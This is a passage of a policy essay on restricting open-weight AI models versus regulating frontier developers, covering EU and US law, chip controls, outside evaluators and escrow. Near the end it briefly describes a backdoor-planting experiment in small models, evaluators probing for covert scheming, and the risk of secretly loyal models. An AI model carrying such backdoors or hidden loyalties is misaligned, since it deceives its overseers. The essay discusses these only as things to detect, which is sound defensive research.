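| Old weights stay dangerous | 0.5 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Restrict |
| Developers keep their influence | 3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.30 | Stay open |
| Both persist equally | 3 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.80 | Stay open |

ARTEX shows why w is unlikely to be zero. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Published weights would also persist, though the danger from them would fade as people patched their software. The danger from a model that helped with biological weapons might last much longer. Khawam notes that export controls can still work at some chokepoints after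 publication, which would reduce w somewhat for models too large to run at home.

The value of p depends on what developers do with a year of weaker competition. Higher prices alone would have little lasting effect, because customers could return to open models later. The effects of lobbying that weakened the eventual law could last for years, and those of a successful coup might last indefinitely.

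Delay can also make a restriction more expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it cost billions of dollars. A company can replace a model more easily than a radio mast, so the comparison probably overstates the cost. Still, every year of unrestricted use adds businesses that would oppose a ban, which makes the early campaign that Alexander considers hopeless look even harder.

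### Irreversible mistakes on both sides

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed what economists call quasi-option value, the value of the information people gain by putting off an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but an owner who preserves it for now can still clear it after learning what it is worth.

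The same reasoning can support holding back a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that publishing it brings 10 units of benefit if it is harmless and 30 units of harm if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 2 units on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefit of publishing a harmless one to 8 units. Waiting is then worth 6.4 units on average (0.8 × 8), because the developer will publish only if the model is harmless.

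This is a more precise version of the argument that governments should control irreversible releases first, but it leaves out any lasting harm from the year of waiting. If a year of restrictions also carried a 10% chance of a lasting concentration of power, with a loss of 50 units, waiting would be worth only 1.4 units, and publishing now would be better.

Climate policy has the same difficulty. The OECD points out that a government can't recover what it spends on reducing emissions, but can't reverse the warming either if it waits. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible environmental damage in deciding when to act. That finding doesn't establish how large p and w are for AI, but it shows why "avoid the irreversible mistake" can't settle the question when both choices could lead to one. A precautionary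 argument for either order needs at least rough estimates of how likely, harmful and lasting each mistake would be.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever the decision. This is only partly true of open weights. Tests of closed models can show which dangerous abilities open models may have some months later, and a restriction wouldn't stop those tests. But Alexander's plan depends on learning how criminals use an open model, which nobody can observe until somebody publishes it. Nor can anyone fully observe what the largest developers would do without open competitors until a restriction removes those competitors. Laboratory trials and tests of closed models are especially valuable because they can improve the estimate of m without risking either irreversible mistake.

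## What governments have restricted so far

Almost no law yet stops a company from publishing a model's weights. The European Union applies the same safety duties to the strongest open and closed models. Three American states regulate frontier developers but mostly do not restrict open releases. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with American developers and on narrow measures against Chinese products. Because the strongest open models are Chinese, most of the restrictions it could impose would affect American companies much more than foreign developers or criminals.

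### Where Europe's exemption ends

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

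The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Leading models had already reached this level when the Act took effect, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024). Even if anyone can download such a model, its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

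A common rule of thumb shows which models the threshold catches:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the European threshold but well below the 10<sup>26</sup> that American laws generally use. The European exemption for free and open-source models therefore helps publishers of small and medium-sized models, but probably not publishers of the models that could best replace a frontier developer's. A model released under Kimi K3's licence might not qualify at any size, because the licence restricts large hosting businesses.

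Europe has come closest to regulating open and closed models at the same time, since these duties have applied to new models of both kinds since August 2025. They are harder for open developers to meet. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an open developer can only take down its own download page. Whether the Act becomes a ban on the strongest open releases depends largely on whether regulators count safeguards that users can remove toward compliance.

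### Evidence first in Washington, a shutdown duty in California

In 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on the risks of powerful open models, which he defined as those with tens of billions of parameters. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received more than 330 public comments. In July 2024, it advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence before deciding whether to restrict open models. The report was not binding and had no effect on open releases. Its advice resembled Scott Alexander's proposal to wait for visible harm, but the NTIA would also have accepted evidence from tests and audits, which can be gathered before anyone is hurt.

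California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, the following month. It applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and required their developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". This worried supporters of open weights, but the requirement covered only models and modified versions that the developer controlled. If control meant only copies on the developer's own servers, a developer that published its weights could easily have complied, but a shutdown would have left every other copy running. The developer could not have complied if control meant more than that. Fenwick thought it might remain unclear where a developer's control over published models ended.

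The bill's requirement that developers protect their models against "unsafe post-training modifications" was probably a bigger obstacle, because people download open weights partly to modify them. The bill also barred developers from making users accept liability in exchange for access, so a publisher could not have used its licence to pass on the risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

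### The state laws that passed

A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety plan and follow it. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law doesn't require a shutdown capability or give officials a veto over releases. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but a developer that chooses to publish its weights doesn't breach the law by doing so.

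New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows the Californian law. The version the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban could have blocked some open releases, but the final version omits it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) counts SB 315 in Illinois as a closely related law.

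These states have regulated frontier developers first, but only lightly, and none has committed to restricting open weights later. An open developer above the thresholds has much the same paperwork as a closed one. The laws would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese company with no staff or assets in America, even if its models are popular there.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would largely replace the state laws with national rules. Its duties increase with a developer's size.

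| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, and report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit, and register with the government |
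| Very large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Let a licensed outside body assess, at least every six months, whether its precautions are good enough |

An earlier draft defined a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The new test also covers companies that spend billions on AI before they earn much from it.

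The bill treats releasing weights as a "substantial modification" of a model. A company that had sold a model as a service would therefore have to publish a new report, with any assessments of catastrophic risk made under its safety plan, before or when it released the weights. It wouldn't need permission to release them, but failing to publish the report could cost it up to $1 million a day.

The outside assessors would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Geoffrey Hinton's proposal, except that nobody would have to approve each release. The bill does not specify which benefits count, so a developer could argue that publishing weights protects people against concentrated power.

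The bill also partly addresses the problem that each open release raises the baseline for the next. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse dangerous answers by saying that a rival's model gives them too. However, the definition covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that anything a downloadable model provides is public.

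It is also unclear how the rules treat people who adapt open models. The 10<sup>26</sup> total includes the original training and later fine-tuning. A university that spent $5,000 fine-tuning a very large open model could arguably count as having trained a frontier model, and might have to publish reports on it. Regulators would have to settle this, because few universities would risk a penalty of $1 million a day.

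### Stopping a model in an emergency

The bill's most powerful provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a serious attack or crime by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

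A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Together, they could delay an open release by up to 135 days, about as long as open models' average lag. The Secretary could renew the final order for 90 days at a time, but only by showing each time that the danger still existed.

Once the weights were public, an order would achieve much less. It would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

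Some hosts might be easier to restrict. The bill lets the Secretary stop a frontier developer from offering "a frontier model", and does not specify that the developer must have built it. Google trains frontier models and, as The Decoder notes, sells access to open models through its services. The Secretary could therefore probably order Google to stop hosting a dangerous Chinese model above the threshold. This power would not cover a small cloud company that had never trained such a model, unless it was working with the developer.

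The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give reasons for an order, and developers could ask for a hearing within the department and later go to court. This would be a clear improvement on the June order against Anthropic. But courts could not normally review an order during the provisional stage, and a government could still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

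The emergency power has no waiting period, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. If the bill became law in January 2027, those plans would be due in January 2028. The rules for licensing outside assessors would be due in July 2027, and very large developers would have to hire an assessor within a year of the first licence. Even if the government issued that licence as soon as the rules were due, these developers could wait until July 2028 to hire one. The government could therefore stop models well before outside experts began checking the largest developers' precautions.

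### Washington in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December on a larger package. Another 11 bills in that package had left a House committee, but none had reached the House floor.

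Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would let states keep stricter laws. It would require disclosures and audits when AI systems do much of the work of building new ones, which would cover the kind of progress that worries the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". The Democrats would not take control until January, so the two parties had little time to agree on anything in December.

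Until Congress passes a law, the government depends mainly on developers' cooperation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes how the June executive order asked developers for early access to new models. In August, The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the tests would not include Chinese open-weight models. American developers were therefore under more pressure to submit to tests than the Chinese companies whose models anyone could download. In September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves under the accord, and no court can enforce it.

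Congress has also considered the AI Kill Switch Act, which was a response to the Hugging Face break-in and covers only hosted models. It would let the government shut down or restrict any that are risky, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House committee has approved, would promote American open models but would not stop American businesses from downloading Chinese ones. The Commerce Department would publish comparisons of the cost, performance and use of American open models and those from "foreign adversaries", according to the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the bill's sponsor. The department would also announce the risks of the foreign models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times calls these warnings a double standard.

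Federal policy does not clearly follow any of the proposed orders. The government had no binding general law for frontier developers, but it had already ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. That looks like restricting open weights first, though the order covered only the government's own use of one company's products. The government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models in June, whereas no law on open weights has forced an open developer to withdraw a model.

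### What each restriction would reach

The table compares five possible restrictions. It assumes that the strongest open models remain Chinese, and that foreign governments don't impose the same measures.

| Restriction | A criminal who wants an open model | A US company | A Chinese developer | Who gains market power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on open releases by US developers | Can download a Chinese model | Cannot publish weights, but can use Chinese ones | Loses its American open competitors | Chinese publishers and closed US developers |
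| Ban on hosting Chinese models | Can use a foreign host or a small model at home | Loses the largest models unless it has its own hardware | Can still publish, but loses American hosts | Closed US developers and owners of hardware |
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | Ignores the ban | Has to switch | Loses American users | Closed US developers, and US publishers of open models |
| Ban on chip sales to China | Keeps existing models, but may wait longer for better ones | Can use any model, though chipmakers lose sales | Has less computing power | Closed US developers now, perhaps Chinese chipmakers later |
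| Limits on distillation | Keeps existing models, but may wait longer for better ones | May also lose a way to train cheaper models | Learns less from American models | Closed US developers |

None of the five measures would stop a determined criminal from using a model that is already public. Four would give closed American developers more market power in almost any circumstances. The effect of the fifth, a ban on domestic releases, is less certain because most customers could move to a Chinese open model.

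A ban on domestic releases is the hardest to defend, because criminals could use a better Chinese model instead. It would also bar releases by the American developers best placed to offer an alternative to Chinese models. A ban makes more sense for a dangerous ability that no Chinese open model has yet, or if China has agreed to a similar ban.

Hosting restrictions reach further, at least for models as large as Kimi K3, but they would affect companies unequally. A bank with its own data centre could keep running the model, while a start-up that rented its computing power would have to go back to a closed vendor or use a smaller model. The customers with the least bargaining power would therefore lose much of the hedge.

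The cost of banning businesses from using Chinese models depends on what replaces them. At OpenRouter's average prices in 2025, a start-up that spent $10,000 a month on open models would pay about $81,000 for the same number of tokens from closed ones, though it would probably drop some of the work instead. The increase would be much smaller if a good American open model were available, which is one reason to build alternatives before imposing a ban.

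Chip controls affect the developer directly. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba, although none had been delivered. Hyperstack needed 32 older processors to run each copy of K3. Even at that rate, the 75,000 chips approved for Alibaba could run more than 2,300 copies.

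By November, policy had turned toward tighter controls. Nvidia had stopped H200 shipments to China, and on 16 November the department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in other countries. Congress considered adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, with support from the House leaders of both parties. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Some chips still get past the controls, though. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes China's use of both legal and illegal means to advance its AI.

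Chip controls work slowly. They might delay the next Chinese model, but they do nothing about Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded. They also give Chinese companies more reason to publish weights, so they could lead to more open releases in the short run, even though they are meant to weaken Chinese AI.

Limits on distillation are hard to enforce because a closed developer has to distinguish someone copying its model from an ordinary heavy user. Yeni Safak reports that US investigators found Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. In July, the White House science director said that Moonshot "may have operated a covert platform" for this purpose, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Stricter identity checks would catch some of these accounts, but would also let closed vendors monitor and exclude more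 customers. If Interconnects is right that distillation contributed little to K3, these measures would slow Chinese developers only slightly.

### The November report on Chinese models

On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Of the three companies it examined, Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, the delivery company DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its main model on one of Moonshot's.

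The companies chose Chinese models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. According to the report's figures, given in Lawfare (Uren 2026), 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The report warned that such data could "drastically understate" use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run on their own machines. But OpenRouter mostly serves developers, so its figures don't represent all American AI use. The report also did not calculate what it costs a company to run a model itself.

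Investigators did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at the three companies. They warned that ordinary security tests might miss dangers, a warning Uren calls "a bit handwavy" since hidden faults are possible in any AI system. DoorDash already treated the models' outputs as untrusted and checked that nobody had tampered with the files. Such precautions suggest that businesses can reduce some of the risk without a ban, although a few careful companies can't show that everyone else is safe.

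The chairmen made 12 recommendations, none of which had become law when their report came out. They wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water networks. Companies and agencies would get a list of the models inside each product, and an independent board would investigate serious AI incidents. The chairmen also called for tougher action against distillation and common standards with allies, and opposed excessive regulation of American AI.

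This would restrict open weights first, though narrowly, because government contractors would lose Chinese models before any binding federal law applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. The restriction seems reasonable for a power station, because an attack could hurt many people and the operator can afford an alternative. It would be harder to justify for an office that summarises public documents.

In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models could offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". Their report therefore proposed a national programme for American open-weight models. Developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities, government customers and lawful access to American frontier models for training. That access would in effect permit distillation at home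 while the government tried to stop it abroad.

Uren considers this programme the best idea in the report, and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against the part on training. The programme is the only proposal in the report that would clearly reduce closed developers' market power. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines already publish open models, but Uren judges these models worse than the Chinese ones. The programme would still leave the problem of government power, because officials who supply the computing power and buy the product could demand obedience in return.

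### China's reasons to publish and to stop

Open release suits Chinese companies, which need users and are short of chips, and it also suits their government. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open release reinforces China's industrial dominance. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that wide use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The two House chairmen also describe cheap Chinese models as part of a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent.

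These warnings apply more to future models than to existing ones. If Beijing quarrelled with Brazil, it could not switch off a copy of Kimi K3 on a Brazilian server, but it could stop the next version from reaching Brazil. A Brazilian ministry that had built its services on Chinese models might then make concessions to get it.

China also has growing reasons to stop publishing model weights. Hackers can use a published model against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as American ones. A company with a leading model can earn more by selling access, and a government may not want to give rivals a military advantage. The October proposal for export controls reflected at least the security concerns. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 exceed the two trillion parameters mentioned in the draft. If the final rule covered published weights and applied based on size alone, the strongest Chinese releases would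 need permission or end altogether. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with "barrier-free access", which Global Times names as a core characteristic of open source.

American policy can influence whether Chinese companies keep publishing model weights. A ban on hosting or business use would take away American users and their feedback, which were among the reasons these companies began publishing. Chip controls encourage them to publish as long as they lack the capacity to serve everyone themselves. American restrictions on use could therefore do little to stop criminals but help persuade Chinese developers to close their next models.

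How much that would weaken open weights as a hedge depends on the next-best open models. Suppose American open models trail Chinese ones by six months. If Chinese releases stopped, open models' average lag behind closed ones would grow from four months to ten once the existing Chinese models had gone out of date. With capability doubling every four months, the best closed models would go from twice as capable as the best open ones to nearly six times as capable. A successful American programme could prevent most of that loss, but it would have to start well before China stopped publishing.

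## What would have to be in place before open weights could be restricted

Supporters of regulating frontier developers first would eventually accept restrictions on open weights, but they rarely say when. Open weights protect people against developers that raise prices, cut off customers or refuse to let outsiders study their models. Restrictions could reasonably begin once other institutions provided the same protection well enough. Passing a safety law would not be enough, because a developer that obeys California's SB 53, for example, can still do all three.

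"Well enough" doesn't have to mean perfectly. Let s be the share of open weights' protection against entrenched power that other institutions could provide. Restricting open weights would then do more good than harm if:

s > 1 − (misuse loss the restriction prevents ÷ entrenchment loss open weights prevent)

In the earlier example where both kinds of harm last equally long, leaving open weights unrestricted for another year avoids 1.20 units of loss from entrenched power and adds 0.80 from misuse. Restricting them would therefore reduce the total loss only if substitutes provided more than a third of the protection that open weights give against entrenched power. If developers kept most of the influence they gained during a ban, the figures would be 1.20 and 0.30, and the substitutes would have to provide more than three quarters. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the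 loss from misuse might exceed the loss from entrenched power, in which case the government shouldn't wait for any substitute.

Published proposals rarely list the conditions that should be met before restricting open weights. The conditions below are based on what open weights do, and legislators could write them into law in advance.

| What open weights provide | Possible substitute | Condition for ending the wait | United States, December 2026 |
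| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An alternative supplier | Antitrust enforcement, a duty to serve customers on fair terms, public computing and models | Ordinary customers can leave any closed developer at a known and bearable cost | Antitrust law exists, but public models near the frontier are only proposals |
| Access after a developer withdraws a model | Notice periods, and copies that an independent party holds | Customers keep the old model long enough to move | Depends on each customer's contract |
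| Access after a government orders a withdrawal | A law that requires reasons, evidence and quick court review | A court can suspend a bad order within days | The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and would delay court review |
| Independent inspection | Audits, evaluators inside companies, supervised access for researchers | Evaluators have a legal right of access, and have published an unwelcome finding without losing it | Voluntary pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |

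The United States seems to have met none of these conditions by December 2026, though it had come closest on inspection.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched an AI auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI defines four levels of assurance in its founding framework and argues that an audit is credible only if the auditors have deep access.

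Outside evaluators' access has grown quickly since then. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

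Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic in October. They have roughly the same access as the staff who assess the models' risks, but they can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the models' architecture. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive.

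OpenAI's terms are tighter. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, including Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

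The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and could decline to renew them. Some evaluators also depend on the companies for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

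Employees may also be afraid to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

The teams are also small. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responds that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

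A law could deal with much of this by giving evaluators a right of access, paying them from a levy on developers instead of through individual contracts, and protecting employees who speak to them. But it couldn't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from the results about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

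The choice of questions matters even more to anyone worried about concentrated power. Apollo will look for signs that OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Evaluators with access to training data might also notice if someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to him. But Apollo's assessment doesn't cover how OpenAI treats its customers or what it does for governments, and a model that does what its developer intends can still help that developer gain too much power.

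### Access for outside researchers

Embedded evaluators answer a few agreed questions, while people with open weights can investigate whatever they like. Supervised access for researchers would preserve more of that freedom. In 2024, the NTIA advised the US government to study open models and help independent researchers get access to certain closed ones.

Asawa and Gonzalez's *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* goes further, calling for new non-profit institutions with enough money and computing capacity to do frontier research, train researchers and advise policymakers. Trusted researchers could study a model's weights under secure conditions. Companies now allow some outside access, but they choose the researchers, limit what those researchers can study and decide when the access ends.

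Asawa and Gonzalez offer nuclear weapons as an imperfect precedent. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. The precedent is a good answer to the claim that only publication can produce independent knowledge. It is less reassuring about concentrated power, because those scientists had no control over the weapons they could criticise.

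The institutions could also lose their independence. Asawa and Gonzalez observe that the frontier developers arguably began with similar aims, then brought in profit-seeking investors to cover the cost of research. To prevent this, Asawa and Gonzalez propose permanent backing from governments, companies and philanthropists. Having several funders would help, but researchers would still need someone's permission to continue, which they would not need with a downloaded model.

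### Another supplier

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders from Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products. A restriction would leave many companies like theirs looking for another supplier.

Antitrust law could keep several closed developers competing, for instance by stopping them from merging or fixing prices. But cases can take years, while a company's position in AI can change within months. Some people also want to loosen antitrust law for AI developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats competition between developers as a collective action problem, in which each may neglect safety because it expects the others to. An article in Lawfare therefore proposes legal protection for developers that cooperate on safety. Sharing information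 about an attack does little harm, but regular meetings between the few leading developers could make it easier for them to agree on the terms they offer customers.

A duty to serve customers on fair terms would be more direct. Telephone companies have long had similar duties. For AI, the duty could cover an explanation of decisions, some say over conditions, a practical way to change provider and an independent review. The study of human rights in the European Union found these missing where concentrated power does most harm. The FRONTIER Act has no such duty because its duties concern catastrophic risk.

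Such a duty would have to let a developer refuse a customer who seems to be planning an attack. A dishonest developer could use the same excuse to refuse a competitor, so customers would need reasons for a refusal and somewhere to appeal. A regulator would also have to decide what price is fair. At present, the price of hosting an open model gives a rough idea of what the computing costs, because many hosts compete to run the same weights. A ban on open models would remove that benchmark.

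Public models could supply a benchmark and an alternative to restricted models. The two House chairmen who investigated Chinese models want a national programme for American open weights. The ATOM Project, a campaign whose supporters include Jeremy Howard and the head of Hugging Face, also calls for American open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that safer open models should be a national priority. But a strict limit on open releases would apply to these models too. The substitute would therefore have to be a public service, in which a government or university kept the weights and sold access at cost.

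That service would protect customers from a private monopoly, but it could cost billions of dollars for each new frontier model. It would not help people who fear the government that owns it. Several countries could run such a service jointly so that no single country could exclude a user, but they would have to agree on who may use it and for what.

### Protection against being cut off

Legislators could require a developer to give customers several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except in an emergency. They could also borrow escrow from software contracts. The developer would deposit the weights with an independent party, which would let another host run the model if the developer went out of business or cut off its customers without good reason. The deposit would need excellent security, because anyone who stole the weights could publish them.

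Escrow would help little against a government, which could also order the independent party to stop. Protection against the state has to come mostly from law. The FRONTIER Act would provide some, but its provisional orders could last 45 days, normally without court review. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, so a similar order under the act could do all its damage before a judge reviewed it.

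Governments also have informal ways to control a company. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. Both commitments may be sensible, but a company that has just lost its main product for weeks is in a poor position to refuse them, and a court can't easily review a promise made under pressure.

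Limits on how the government itself uses AI, such as those Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want for military systems, are worth having whether or not open weights are restricted, because open weights offer little protection against a government planning a coup. Such a government might ignore the limits, but officers and engineers could still cite them as grounds to refuse.

### A trade for open releases

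Some proposals would keep part of the hedge rather than replace it. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, Manhattan Institute, October 2026) proposes giving frontier developers the antitrust protection they want for cooperating against theft and distillation. In return, any developer that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

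The schedule matters because American open releases are now irregular, and a business can't plan around a model that may have no successor. Licences matter too, as 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. A dependable series of American models would also make the hedge less reliant on Beijing.

The trade is more realistic than asking for generosity because it gives closed developers something they want in exchange for more competition. But it is optional, and a developer would refuse if it expected to lose more revenue to its own open models than it gained from cooperating. A developer that accepted might release the weakest model that counted as "capable". According to the proposal itself, a release must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual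 property, and few models will satisfy all three.

The order of the steps would also matter. If developers received antitrust protection first and the evaluators then rejected every open model, closed vendors would cooperate more closely and customers would have no new alternative. Congress could avoid this by making the protection lapse whenever a scheduled release failed to appear, whatever the reason. That would put some pressure on evaluators to approve a doubtful model, so someone other than the developers would have to appoint them.

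### Small copies of large models

In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5% as many parameters and would learn from the same training data, then from the large model's outputs. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that means 14 to 140 billion parameters. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model.

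Their case depends on lessons from small models carrying over to large ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters, so that a trigger made it misbehave. The researchers found an adjustment to the model's internal calculations that suppressed the behaviour. They then translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%.

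The result is encouraging, but the largest of those models was only six times the size of the smallest, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it represents. A large model may also have abilities, or ways of hiding its behaviour, that the small one lacks. A developer who had given the large model a secret loyalty could also leave that loyalty out of the analog.

Analogs would preserve some inspection but very little exit, because Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately make them too weak to replace the product. They would usefully supplement embedded evaluators, since thousands of people could study them without asking permission.

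### Release after a delay or a test

Delaying the release of open weights would preserve more of people's ability to leave closed providers than banning it would. Suppose a law let developers publish a model's weights only 12 months after the first closed model with similar abilities. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, the best closed models could complete tasks eight times as long as the newest open ones could. When a closed model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, an open one could complete two-hour tasks.

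Two hours is plenty for sorting emails or summarising a patient's notes. In the earlier example of a company choosing a vendor, a single closed vendor could charge up to $900,000 a year. The year-old model would lower that limit to $270,000 for routine work, or to $610,000 for work where better quality was worth much more. The delayed release would therefore protect customers quite well in routine work and somewhat in demanding work.

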